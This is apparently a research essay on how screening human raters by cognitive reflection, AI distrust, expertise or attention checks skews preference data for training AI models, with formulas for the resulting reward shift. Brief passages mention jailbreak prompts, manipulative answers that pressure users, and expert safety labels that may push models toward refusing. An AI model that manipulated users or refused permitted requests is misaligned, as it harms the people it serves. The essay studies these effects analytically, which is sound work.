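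Politically, reflection scores are linked mainly with social conservatism, meaning traditional views on matters such as family and sexuality. *Link between intuitive thinking and social conservatism is stronger in weird societies* cites a 2018 meta-analysis by Jost and colleagues that found a correlation of −0.15 between reflection scores and social conservatism. With that correlation, the more socially conservative half of the applicants would make up 42% of the top quarter and 40% of the top tenth. This tilt is noticeable but smaller than the one arithmetic tests produce between men and women. *Reflective liberals and intuitive conservatives* (2015) also found the difference chiefly between social conservatives and social liberals.

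Jost and colleagues found a weaker correlation with economic conservatism. *The relationship between cognitive style and political orientation depends on the measures* describes research in which economic views were generally unrelated to cognitive style, and a replication in a non-Western sample. Selecting raters by cognitive ability may even tilt the pool slightly toward economic conservatives. *Assessing the Relationship Between Cognitive Ability and Economic Ideology*, a meta-analysis covering 46,426 people, found that people with higher ability were slightly more conservative on economic questions, with a correlation of 0.07. Results varied so widely between studies that the average is a poor guide to any particular group of applicants. Survey data in the same work suggest that income and the need for certainty influence this relationship in opposite directions.

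Some researchers find no political difference. Kahan (2013), in *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection*, reports that conservatives did no better or worse than liberals on the reflection test. Libertarians may account for part of the disagreement. They place themselves on the conservative side when a survey offers only one left-right scale, but they score higher on analytic thinking than either liberals or conservatives, so they can raise the conservative average and hide low scores among social conservatives. The link between social conservatism and low scores is also stronger in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic ("WEIRD") societies.

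A developer could easily miss this kind of tilt if it asked the raters who pass to place themselves on a single left-right scale. Even if it found as many conservatives as liberals, many of those counted as conservatives could be libertarians, and the pool might still have too few people with traditional views on family or religion. To detect the tilt, the developer would have to ask about social and economic views separately.

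### Distrust of AI

A questionnaire on distrust seems a more direct way to find sceptics, but the choice of question strongly affects who is selected. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults, conducted in February. Adults under 30 were more likely than older people to expect AI to have a negative effect on society and on themselves, so a screen based on those expectations would favour the young. A screen for people who never use chatbots would instead favour the old, because about three quarters of adults aged 65 and over never use one, compared with about four in ten or fewer of those under 50.

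Party differences have reversed within two years. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, the figure had fallen to 61% among Republicans and risen to 74% among Democrats. If a developer had recruited only people who lacked confidence, from equal numbers of Republican and Democratic applicants, its raters would have been 56% Republican in 2024 and 55% Democratic in 2026.

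Attitudes to AI companies have also divided along party lines. In 2026, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans were not confident that American companies would develop AI responsibly. Two years earlier, the parties did not differ meaningfully. The Washington Times (2026) links the shift to an administration that promotes AI. It also describes another poll, in which 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said they had become more positive about AI over the past year.

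Yet a more general question shows almost no party difference. *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) reports a Pew survey in which 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. People can worry about AI in general for many reasons, including jobs and privacy. Questions about the government or companies also measure what people think of whoever is in charge.

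None of these polls tested whether distrustful people are harder to persuade. Trust in AI made only a modest difference in the conspiracy experiments. A developer might therefore accept a politically skewed pool of raters in exchange for a small increase in resistance to persuasion, and part of that resistance may have little to do with careful judgment.

### When resistance comes from partisanship

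*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) shows how partisanship alone can make people harder to persuade. The researchers recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each participant exchanged three rounds of messages with ChatGPT, which the researchers had instructed to argue for the economists' view without inventing evidence.

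Before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group saw no message about bias. Another read an even-handed warning that AI systems can be biased despite efforts to prevent it. A third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The last group read the same message as the third, along with facts about the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from the opposing party (Donald Trump for Democrats, Nancy Pelosi for Republicans).

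Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a 0-to-4 scale in the group that saw no message, by 0.93 in the group that read the shorter partisan message, and by 0.86 in the group that read the longer one, which added material on Altman. The longer message reduced persuasion by 28%, with a margin of error from 16% to 40%. The share of participants who fully reversed their view dropped from 34.4% to 22.1%.

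If the economists are right, the partisan messages lowered the share of true claims that people yield to. The experiment didn't include arguments for false claims, so the messages might have protected people from those as well. But the participants who became more resistant had not become more knowledgeable or reflective. The researchers assigned them to groups at random, and the groups differed only in a short text about which political side ChatGPT favored.

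Some of this resistance might still count as good judgment, since it can be reasonable to discount a biased source, but two details make that less convincing. First, the even-handed warning had almost no effect, although it told people to treat AI systems as helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth on contested issues. Second, the partisan messages still reduced persuasion when DiGiuseppe and Robison accounted for whether the mistaken belief went against the participant's own party. For example, if a supposedly liberal chatbot argues against rent control, a Republican who supports rent control has reason to take the argument more seriously, because it goes against the chatbot's alleged bias.

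A developer could easily mistake this reaction for careful thought. Participants who saw the longer message wrote more and argued back more, rather than withdrawing or brushing the arguments aside. A screen that rewards candidates for challenging an AI would favor them whether or not their objections were good.

Democrats and Republicans reacted to the messages about equally strongly, so neither party is clearly more resistant by nature. Which party a screen favours depends on which one regards the AI as hostile. Among people who had seen no message, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that ChatGPT was biased against their side. A persuasion test that presented its AI as ChatGPT might therefore pass more Republicans, while a questionnaire about AI companies might pass more Democrats. Jones and colleagues avoided part of the problem in their final experiment by calling the persuader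 "an advisor", though 94% of the people who spoke to the AI recognized it as an AI.

### Experts

Developers are already selecting for expertise, mostly for reasons other than persuasion. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) describes an industry worry that chatbots trained on ordinary ratings had become good at sounding clever but remained unreliable. Software was an exception, since a computer can check whether code runs. A financial analysis or an advertisement has no such test, so AI companies have spent billions of dollars on professionals who write detailed standards for good work in their fields.

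Mercor, a company whose experts write rubrics for AI laboratories, says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* lists astronomers, psychologists, lawyers, investment bankers, comedians and poets among the people Mercor looks for. A dermatologist can earn up to $250 an hour and a poet up to $150. Some of the work does not need rare knowledge. One woman trained in video editing applied for a job paying up to $45 an hour and has spent about six months on tasks such as captioning clips and rating generated videos.

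Very little is known about the politics, age or nationality of these experts. The press reports describe their occupations and pay, and some individuals' circumstances. Requiring formal credentials excludes many people, since most American adults do not have a bachelor's degree. The reports also suggest that the work attracts people who have lost jobs or cannot find enough to do. bianet describes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees, along with full-time employees who want extra income. Mint interviewed a motoring journalist who lost his job after more than 20 years. The Chinese report centres on a woman using the name Katya, who turned to Mercor after AI had automated much of her work in content marketing. Reporters may have chosen these cases because they make good stories, so the cases don't show how common such circumstances are. If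 they are common, the experts may have stronger feelings about AI than other members of their professions.

Passing the interview requires more than a credential. According to bianet, the AI avatars that conduct the interviews are designed to judge how logically candidates think from their cadence, enunciation and pacing alone. Some applicants with doctorates reported online that they couldn't get a contract and saw no pattern in who did. Such a test could easily disadvantage even excellent experts if they are interviewed in a second language or have a speech impediment. Mercor's claimed acceptance rate of 1% to 2% would make even a small disadvantage important. Suppose two groups apply in equal numbers and one scores 0.2 standard deviations lower on the interview for reasons unrelated to the job. That group would make up 44% of the people hired if the top quarter of applicants were accepted,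 but 38% if only the top 2% were.

Experts may also have to make judgments outside their field. In her second project, Katya graded chatbot conversations, many of them apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam who were practising English. She had to assess how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was appropriate. A background in journalism and marketing helps her judge English prose, but not what tone a learner in Vietnam finds appropriate.

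Selecting raters for expertise is easiest to justify when they can use it to check an answer. *Annie, Are You Okay?* suggests that people who know less about a subject have fewer grounds for contesting an argument that an AI has built from the evidence and tailored to them. A lawyer's training helps her find problems in a draft contract, but she is about as well placed as anyone else to judge the tone of an English lesson.

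### Attention checks

Almost every survey already screens respondents with attention checks, which seem neutral. An attention check is a question that anybody can answer if they read it, such as an instruction to pick "strongly disagree". Researchers often discard the people who fail, which is similar to a developer removing careless raters. Survey researchers have argued about the side effects of this practice for more than a decade.

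*Can we turn shirkers into workers?* (2016) notes that dropping inattentive respondents may leave a sample that no longer represents the population, but that keeping them can spoil the results with random or careless answers. Kane, Velez and Barabas (2023), in *Analyze the attentive and bypass bias*, warn that existing attention checks may introduce bias. They instead propose measuring attention before the experiment begins, using objective questions about a short mock text.

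In research included in Li (2022), a survey that used instructed-response questions gave a biased picture of important political attitudes and behaviour when the analysis ignored attention. Inattentive people evidently gave different answers from everyone else, but it was hard to tell from the survey whether they held different views or had clicked without reading.

Keeping careless raters and dropping them can both bias the result. Suppose 90% of raters read the answers and prefer a blunt one to a gentle one by 70% to 30%. The other 10% click at random, but would prefer the gentle one by 70% to 30% if they read properly. The true preference for bluntness in the whole group is then 66%. Keeping the random clicks gives 68% and dropping those raters gives 70%, so dropping them produces the larger error.

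When the pandemic brought many newcomers to Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online labour platform, in 2020, the participant pool became more diverse and more representative. The newcomers were also less attentive, and participants scored lower on the reflection test. A strict quality check on such a platform would remove some of the people who had made the pool more representative.

The share of people lost depends on where researchers recruit. Among psychology students taking part for course credit, Jones and colleagues excluded 65 of 486 (13%) for failing easy questions, consulting outside sources or answering too fast. Among paid participants from the research platform Prolific, they excluded 15 of 401 (4%). The students may have cared less, or the Prolific workers may have had more practice at spotting checks. If practice explains the difference, a low failure rate partly measures experience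 with surveys, another trait that ordinary AI users don't share.

### Behavioural tests

Testing directly how candidates respond to persuasion may skew the pool less than a questionnaire or a reflection test. In the conspiracy experiments, belief change did not vary significantly with education, religiosity, age or party, so a developer who kept the people whose beliefs changed least in such a conversation would probably pass similar shares of each group. Reflection scores, however, are related to religiosity, and answers to the distrust questions are related to party.

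However, the result depends on the questions in the test. Half of Jones and colleagues' 30 questions were about physics, and most of the others were about probability or logic. The sourdough starter question is a version of Frederick's third problem, in which a patch of lily pads doubles every day. If a developer scored candidates on their final accuracy, people who are good at maths would begin with more right answers and pass more often, and the gap between men and women on arithmetic tests could return.

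The final experiment by Jones and colleagues offers a partial solution. They chose each participant's conversation topics from questions that person had already answered. The participant had got two of the first four right and two wrong, and the fifth was equally likely to be either. On the first four, a strong mathematician therefore starts with as many right answers as a weak one, and the score depends on which corrections each accepts. The strong mathematician may still be better at judging the arguments, though a developer could reduce this advantage by drawing questions from a wider range of subjects.

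A test of individuals also has to be much longer than an experiment that compares groups. Suppose a candidate has ten conversations in which the AI is right and ten in which it is wrong, and yields at the rates that Jones and colleagues found for AI advisers in their final experiment, 78% and 63%. Her true discernment, the difference between these rates, is 15 percentage points, but her measured score would have a standard error of about 20 points. Many candidates would pass or fail by luck, even after up to 100 minutes of conversation. The people who pass would look like the people who applied, because selection would be almost random. Four times as many conversations would halve the error, and at that length any real differences between groups would begin to affect who passes.

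## How raters' backgrounds change the preferences they record

A screen that passes fewer women, religious people or social conservatives changes the preference data only if those people would have chosen different answers. On a multiplication problem, raters who can multiply will choose the correct answer whatever their politics, and if two of them disagree, one has made a mistake. But raters can fully understand two answers and still disagree about which is ruder, which is too cautious, or whether the assistant should have refused.

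For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people born in 75 countries what they wanted from an AI system. Participants marked their agreement on a slider scored from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness all averaged between 86 and 89, with a standard deviation of about 15. Participants differed much more on whether an AI system should match their values, which averaged 54 with a standard deviation of 26. These scores reflect stated priorities, and people who all care about factuality can still disagree about what the facts are.

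### Offensive language

The best-studied case is offensive language. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues had 641 Americans rate the same 15 social media posts. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people without swearing, five were in African American English, and five contained harmless swearing.

Conservatives rated the prejudiced posts as less racist than liberals did (a correlation of −0.44), as did people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs (−0.57). Squaring these correlations shows that politics accounts for about 19% of the variation between people, and racist beliefs for about 33%. Women's ratings were a third of a standard deviation higher than men's, which accounts for only about 3%. Black and white participants did not differ significantly in how racist they found these posts.

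Conservatives were more lenient about some posts, but they rated the posts in African American English as more offensive than liberals did. People with traditional values also objected more to swearing. A pool with too few conservatives would therefore be stricter about some posts and more lenient about others.

The correlations come from each person's average over a few carefully chosen posts, so they overstate how well politics predicts a single judgment. In a second study, Sap and colleagues had 173 people rate 571 posts, with six ratings per post. Racist beliefs and views on the harm of hate speech still predicted the ratings of prejudiced posts, but more weakly, and politics, gender and race no longer showed a clear association with those ratings.

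Later work also found that some demographic differences depend on the method of analysis. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) collected 13,036 offensiveness ratings of Reddit comments from 262 people. Women's and men's ratings did not differ significantly, but Black raters scored comments about 0.3 points higher than white raters on a five-point scale. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) reanalysed the same ratings and found that no demographic trait had a reliable effect by itself.

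They suggest the difference may come from how the two analyses treat individual raters. The earlier one accounted for differences in how offensive the comments were, but not in how strict the raters were. Each person gave about 50 ratings. If an analysis counts these as 50 separate pieces of evidence about that person's group, a few strict raters can look like a group difference. The newer method also pushes small, uncertain effects towards zero, so it could have hidden a small real difference.

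Maurer and colleagues examined three other datasets of harmful language and found that combinations of rater traits often mattered more than single traits. In one, older conservatives gave lower hate-speech ratings than younger ones, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger ones. An analysis of age alone would not show this because the two patterns cancel out. In the Reddit data, hateful words affected older raters' scores more than younger raters'. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) likewise found that race, gender and age interact in judgments of chatbot safety, and that their effects depend on how harmful the conversation is.

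Two pools of raters with similar demographics may still make different judgments. Maurer and colleagues tested this by randomly splitting one dataset's raters into two demographically similar halves. Both halves had judged the same comments, but only about half of the effects the researchers found appeared in both.

### How much demographics explain

*Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024) found that traits such as age, gender and politics explain less than 10% of the variation in human labels for many language tasks. The text itself matters a good deal. In the Reddit study, the comments' average scores correlated at 0.67 with their average scores from different raters in an earlier dataset. Individual raters agreed much less with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

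Individuals also differ in which AI systems they like. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on anonymous AI answers. On average, the users' rankings had a correlation with the overall ranking of only 0.04 using the standard reward formula, but 0.43 using Elo ratings, a scoring method borrowed from chess. Because both methods were applied to the same votes, this large gap suggests that many individual rankings were noisy, so the lower figure probably exaggerates how much people's tastes differ.

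Demographic differences can matter even when they are small. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another prefer a blunt answer. In a pool with equal numbers from each, group membership explains 1% of the variation in choices and is almost useless for predicting any one person's choice. Even so, the larger group determines which answer wins a majority. Adding raters tends to average out individual quirks, but it doesn't remove a difference between groups if the new raters come from the same skewed pool.

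### Preferences about AI answers

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate AI answers to prompts about gender. Each participant judged five answers on five qualities. The researchers tested whether the ratings differed by gender, age, politics or ethnicity, and found these differences:

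| Quality | Significant group differences |
|---|---|
| Toxicity | Men 18% lower than women |
| Stereotypical bias | Men 21% lower than women |
| Helpfulness | People aged 51–60 41% lower than people aged 18–30 |
| Sensitivity | Conservatives 28% higher than liberals; Black participants 58% higher than white participants |
| Emotional awareness | Conservatives 27% higher than liberals; Black participants 44% higher than white participants |

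Only seven of the 20 combinations of quality and trait showed a significant difference. The percentages probably refer to the odds of giving a higher rating, because the statistical model estimates those odds. If so, a 27% difference raises a 50% chance to 56%. Raters within each group also disagreed widely. Agreement on toxicity, measured by alpha, was 0.38 among women and 0.38 among men.

In the conversations that Kirk and colleagues collected, participants chose their own subjects and rated answers from 21 models, all from 2023 or earlier. Mistral's small model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, while Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans. Some of this is chance, because even random samples of 100 people produced quite different rankings. The subject of conversation also changed the order. Zephyr, a small open model, did well on controversial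 subjects and poorly when participants could talk about anything, while Claude 2 did the opposite.

Comparing people who faced the same choice gives clearer evidence. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For a series of everyday requests, participants chose among answers that the researchers had written to reflect different values. Some sets of answers contrasted secular with traditional or religious values, and others self-expression with economic and physical security. In the researchers' example of the first contrast, some users who say "I'm struggling with a loss" would want a reply that affirms their faith, while others would want a secular one.

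In every country, most participants' average choices were fairly balanced, but substantial numbers leaned towards each combination of values. A developer could therefore recruit evenly from all five countries and still miss much of the disagreement within each. Selecting raters with a reflection test is also likely to skew the pool on religious values, since people who score well tend to be less religious.

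*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) uses a newer dataset and models a participant's preference as a baseline plus separate effects of age, ethnicity and politics. Adding separate effects can miss interactions between traits, like the one Maurer and colleagues found between age and ideology, so the researchers also check whether particular combinations of traits produce an unusual number of ties.

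### Experts

Choosing experts as raters can change the labels considerably. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) compared Google's in-house safety experts with a diverse group of 104 Americans. Everyone in the group judged the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The expert label differed from the group's majority label in 34% of the conversations. The experts said unsafe and the majority said safe in 30%, and the reverse happened in 4%.

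A model trained on the experts' labels would learn to treat many more conversations as unsafe. Users might not welcome that, since participants in the PRISM study gave lower scores to answers that refused to engage. But the experts may have noticed real dangers that other people missed. They also write the guidelines that raters follow, so some of the gap may reflect company policy. The comparison doesn't show how much of the disagreement comes from better judgment rather than different standards.

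Aroyo and colleagues arrived at the group of 104 through a quality check, removing 19 of the original 123 raters for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The check removed 14 of 61 men but only 5 of 62 women, so the share of women rose from 50% to 55%. These numbers are small, but the same-label rule could also remove someone who sincerely found nothing unsafe.

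Experts in the same field disagree too. Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, wrote 203 questions about mental healthcare. They designed the questions on diagnosis, treatment and monitoring to have one correct answer each, which a second clinician verified. They deliberately made the 57 questions on triage and record-keeping ambiguous, for example by asking whether to admit a patient against their will. Eight American physicians rated each answer to these from 0 to 100. Their agreement scores ranged across questions from slightly worse than chance to 0.8.

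Most of the ambiguous questions still had one or two answers that were plainly wrong, for instance because they broke clinical procedure. Expertise helps a rater reject those answers, but doesn't settle which of the remaining ones is best. Lamparth and colleagues assume that most of the disagreement is legitimate, because some clinicians apply stricter standards than others. They extended the standard reward formula to allow for this:

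P(A preferred to B) = σ(γ + α(r(A) − r(B)))

Each clinician has her own γ and α, where α measures how sharply she distinguishes better answers from worse ones. The final labels use only the shared scores r, so they describe an average clinician. With eight raters, replacing two or three could easily change that average.

### The missing measurement

None of these studies shows whether people who would pass a persuasion screen prefer different answers on questions of value. To find out, researchers could measure people's cognitive reflection, need for cognition and distrust of AI, then ask them to choose between answers about religion, politics, refusals and tone. A limited search, mainly on reflection and need for cognition, found no study that had done this. The closest was *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), a study of how accurate people thought AI answers were. It measured need for cognition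 with six statements but used the scores only as a control variable.

An indirect estimate suggests that reflection could have only a small effect on ratings of racism. Reflection scores correlate at about −0.15 with social conservatism, and in the first study by Sap and colleagues, conservatism correlated at −0.44 with racism ratings of prejudiced posts. If conservatism were the only link between reflection and those ratings, their correlation would be the product of these two figures, 0.07, and reflection would explain less than half a percent of the variation in ratings.

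Whatever their politics, people who enjoy effortful thinking may prefer long answers with many qualifications, while others might find the same answers tiring or evasive. If so, a model trained only on the first group's choices would become more long-winded. A developer who checked the raters' age, gender and politics would miss this, because the difference would exist within every demographic group.

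Starting to close this gap in the evidence would take little extra work. PRISM already links each rating to a detailed profile of the rater, and a similar project could add the six need-for-cognition statements to its opening survey.

### From raters to models

Ali and colleagues found that group differences carry over into trained models. They trained seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups, and had GPT-4o-mini score the results. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Training on everyone's ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with no such training, about seven times that difference.

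Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on white participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than models trained on Black participants' ratings. These effects did not spread to other qualities. The models trained on women's toxicity ratings, for example, were no more or less emotionally aware. GPT-4o-mini's scores for emotional awareness may also match one group's judgments more closely than another's. Conservatives had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than liberals had, so they might not agree that the models trained on their ratings were less emotionally aware.

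How disagreement was handled mattered more than whether the ratings came from women or men. Keeping every rating lowered toxicity by 0.242, majority voting lowered it by 0.158, and using only the answers on which all raters agreed lowered it by 0.039. Part of the advantage of keeping every rating may come from having more data, since raters disagreed on 85% of the answers. Still, the result is a reason against selecting raters because they agree with each other or with the researchers, as OpenAI partly did for InstructGPT.

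Kirk and colleagues studied a simpler decision, in which a panel picks its favourite existing model for everyone to use. In their American sample, panels of 100 men tended to choose models that suited the whole population less well than those chosen by representative panels of the same size. Panels of 100 white people chose models that suited the population slightly better on average but suited non-white people worse. An average satisfaction score would therefore have made the all-white panels look like an improvement. Smaller panels were also more likely to choose a poorly liked model, so a screen that leaves few raters increases that risk.

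*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) found that reward models also match some social groups' opinions better than others. How closely they matched people's opinions varied by model, but which groups they matched better or worse was consistent across models. This could happen if developers train on the same preference collections or start from similar language models, but the pattern doesn't show which cause is responsible.

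A representative pool would not be enough to correct such a pattern if the answers shown to raters are too alike. Zhang and colleagues found that 21 leading models, when writing in English, almost always gave answers that favoured secular and self-expressive values. Only 41% of participants' preferences fell within the range the models covered. When a model generated four answers to the same request, on average 85% of the sets had no answer reflecting traditional values, and 70% had none reflecting an emphasis on security. A religious rater can't record a preference for an answer that affirms her faith if every answer on the screen is secular, so a skewed pool and a representative one might produce much the same data.

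Zhang and colleagues gave raters more varied answers to choose from by asking a model to write four that represent diverse values. The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%. They used this method to collect 233,319 comparisons from people in the same five countries, and published them as the Community Alignment dataset. More varied answers let raters express preferences that the earlier sets didn't capture, but screening out the people who hold those preferences can then distort the data more.

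### What easily persuaded raters might notice

Easily persuaded people may also have information that other raters lack. A rater who ignores flattery, or never feels pressed to agree, may have nothing to report about an answer that strongly affects someone else. The affected person might record the wrong choice but still report that the assistant kept pushing her or left her confused. No study described here tests this argument.

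Suppose a manipulative answer makes 10% of ordinary raters feel pressured, but only 1% of raters who pass a screen for resistance to persuasion. If ten ordinary raters see the answer, there is a 65% chance that at least one feels pressured and could report it. With ten screened raters, the chance is about 10%, so a developer who relies on them may never learn that the answer is a problem for some users.

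The argument depends on people noticing how an AI is influencing them, and the evidence that they do is mixed. In the stock-ranking study and in Jones and colleagues' first experiment, participants sometimes followed an AI despite recognising its tactics or rating it as unreliable. Their comments could have warned a developer about the AI even though they chose to follow its advice. But listeners in Hackenburg and colleagues' political conversations could barely tell whether their partner was making things up. Someone who doesn't know she has been misled can't report it, though she may still report feeling rushed or flattered.

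Researchers could test this with the kinds of data they already collect. PRISM participants wrote an average of 29 words of feedback on each conversation, and 44% of the judgments in Community Alignment come with a written explanation. If a similar project also measured how easily each rater is persuaded, researchers could check whether the most persuadable raters flag manipulative answers that others miss.

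## How selection shifts the reward model, and what quotas and weights can repair

A formula gives the exact amount by which a screen shifts the average preference in the data. The shift depends on how strict the screen is, how much people disagree, and how strongly passing the screen correlates with preferring one of the answers. It does not depend on the number of raters, so a developer cannot remove the shift by hiring more people who pass.

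### The formula

For a pair of answers, A and B, let V measure how strongly a person prefers A, with negative values for people who prefer B. Let S be 1 for a person who passes the screen and 0 for a person who fails, and let p be the share who pass. The average preference among those who pass is the average of V × S over everyone, divided by p. Subtracting everyone's average preference gives the shift:

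shift = mean(V × S) / p − mean(V) = Cov(V, S) / p

The covariance, Cov(V, S), equals the correlation r between V and S multiplied by their two standard deviations. Since S is always 0 or 1, its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), and the formula becomes:

shift = r × SD(V) × √((1 − p) / p)

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, uses the same identity for surveys, where S records whether a person's answer reaches the data. The identity is algebraic, so it holds regardless of why people pass. Meng also stresses that data can be excellent for one purpose and useless for another, because r differs from question to question. The same raters could have an r of zero for a multiplication problem and a substantial r for a reply to a grieving person.

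In an invented example, V is normally distributed with a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, so 46% of people favour A. A developer keeps the quarter of applicants who score highest on a trait that has a correlation of 0.2 with V. Their average score on the trait is 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, so their average V is about 0.25 (0.2 × 1.27) above the overall average. This makes their average V 0.15, and 56% of them favour A.

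The formula gives the same shift, but with an r of 0.147 instead of 0.2. Passing correlates less with V than the test score does, because a pass or fail result leaves out how far a person scored from the pass mark.

### From the shift to the model's behaviour

The standard reward formula, which turns the gap between two answers' rewards into the probability that a rater prefers one of them, is called the Bradley–Terry model. If A and B have rewards a and b, matching a given split among raters requires the gap a − b to equal the natural logarithm of the share who choose A divided by the share who choose B. When A has less than half the votes, the gap is negative. In the example, it changes sign even with a fairly lenient screen:

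| Applicants who pass | Average preference for A | Raters who favour A | Reward gap, A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −0.10 | 46% | −0.16 |
| Top half | 0.06 | 52% | 0.10 |
| Top quarter | 0.15 | 56% | 0.25 |
| Top tenth | 0.25 | 60% | 0.41 |
| Top 2% | 0.38 | 65% | 0.63 |

Training can then turn a narrow majority into near-constant behaviour. If β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point, a model that balances reward and penalty perfectly ends up with these odds of giving A rather than B:

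new odds = old odds × e^((a − b) / β)

If a model starts out giving the two answers equally often, training it on the top quarter's judgments with the penalty β at 1 would make it give A 56% of the time, which matches the split among those raters. With β at 0.05, it would give A 99% of the time, while training on everyone's judgments would make it give A only 4% of the time. At this lower β, the screen raises the raters' support for A by ten percentage points and the model's rate of giving A by 95.

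In real training, developers stop before the model reaches this balance, and the reward model makes errors. The correlation of 0.2 is also an assumption, and the indirect estimate for reflection scores and ratings of racism was only 0.07. With a correlation of 0.07, a top-quarter cutoff would raise the average preference by 0.09 and leave B just ahead, with 50.4% of the raters. Even at 0.2, the cutoff reverses the majority only on questions where between 40% and 50% of people favour A. On questions with a larger majority, it changes the size of the reward gap but not its sign.

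### Why more raters do not help

With 40 raters from the top quarter, the developer's estimate of the average preference would be about 0.15, with a 95% margin of error of 0.31. That range includes the true value of −0.10. With 400 raters, the margin shrinks to 0.10 and the range runs from 0.06 to 0.25. The estimate is no closer to the true value, which the range now excludes. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". A small sample offers some protection, because the developer can see from its wide margin of error that the estimate is unreliable.

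Meng measures the damage by the size of a simple random sample with the same average squared error. For the top-quarter pool, that size is about 15 people, however many raters the developer hires.

Polls before the 2016 US presidential election show that even a tiny correlation can matter. Data from a large election survey suggested a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it. Meng calculates that, with this correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400. If supporters and opponents are equally numerous and 1% of people respond, a response rate 0.1 percentage points lower among supporters is enough to produce this correlation, and it reduces Trump's share of the sample to 47.5%.

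Nobody can estimate r from the selected people alone, because all of them passed. Pollsters can check their estimates against the election result, but questions about tone have no equivalent result. A developer therefore needs judgments from people who fail the screen, at least on a trial set of comparisons. In the example, 56% of those who pass favour A, compared with 43% of those who fail. If about 200 people from each group judged the pair, the developer would have roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Using many comparisons of the same type would make the test more sensitive.

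### What a reward model does with disagreement

A standard reward model learns from choices without a record of who made them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. It can include the rater's identity, the standard she applied, or a lapse of judgment. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the model ranks answers by a voting rule called Borda count, which scores each answer by the average probability that a rater prefers it to another answer.

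With two answers, this is the same as majority rule, but with more, the results can differ. If 55% of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A, then A beats each of the others with 55% of the vote. But B gets 100% of the vote against C and 45% against A, an average of 72.5%, so the reward model scores B highest.

A screen could reverse that ranking without changing any majority. If it raised the first group's share from 55% to 70%, A's average would be 70% and B's 65%, so the reward model would score A highest. A majority preferred A all along, so a developer who checked only for changed majorities would miss the reversal.

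Comparisons also don't record how much a choice matters to the person making it. In a hypothetical example by Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from its customers. Most of them come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The trained assistant therefore mentions the grant less, which saves most users a little time but deprives others of information they need to afford college. If low-income students are 20% of the raters, doubling their weight still leaves them outvoted.

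This problem has no general solution when the data contain only choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average benefit from anonymous comparisons, however many there are. They also warn that giving more weight to strong preferences can let a small group of people with extreme preferences decide the result.

Developers can detect disagreement with distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each answer a range of scores instead of one. In one test, raters had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness, but the training data didn't record which standard they had used. In one version of the method, differences between the answers accounted for 53% of the variation in scores, compared with 89% and 77% when the model was trained on each half separately. The drop showed that something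 missing from the data was affecting the raters' choices.

Using the range of scores can also make a reward model less likely to favour harmful answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into harmful behaviour. On these prompts, an ordinary reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one 25% of the time. Another version of the researchers' method, which scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its range, did so 13% of the time, but it was about two percentage points less accurate on ordinary requests.

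The method is less useful against a screen, because it can only learn from disagreement among the people who pass. In the top-quarter example, the variance of preferences is 0.97 among those people, compared with 1 in the whole population. The reward model would correctly predict that raters disagree about A and B, but its estimate of the middle of the range would still be wrong.

### Quotas and weights

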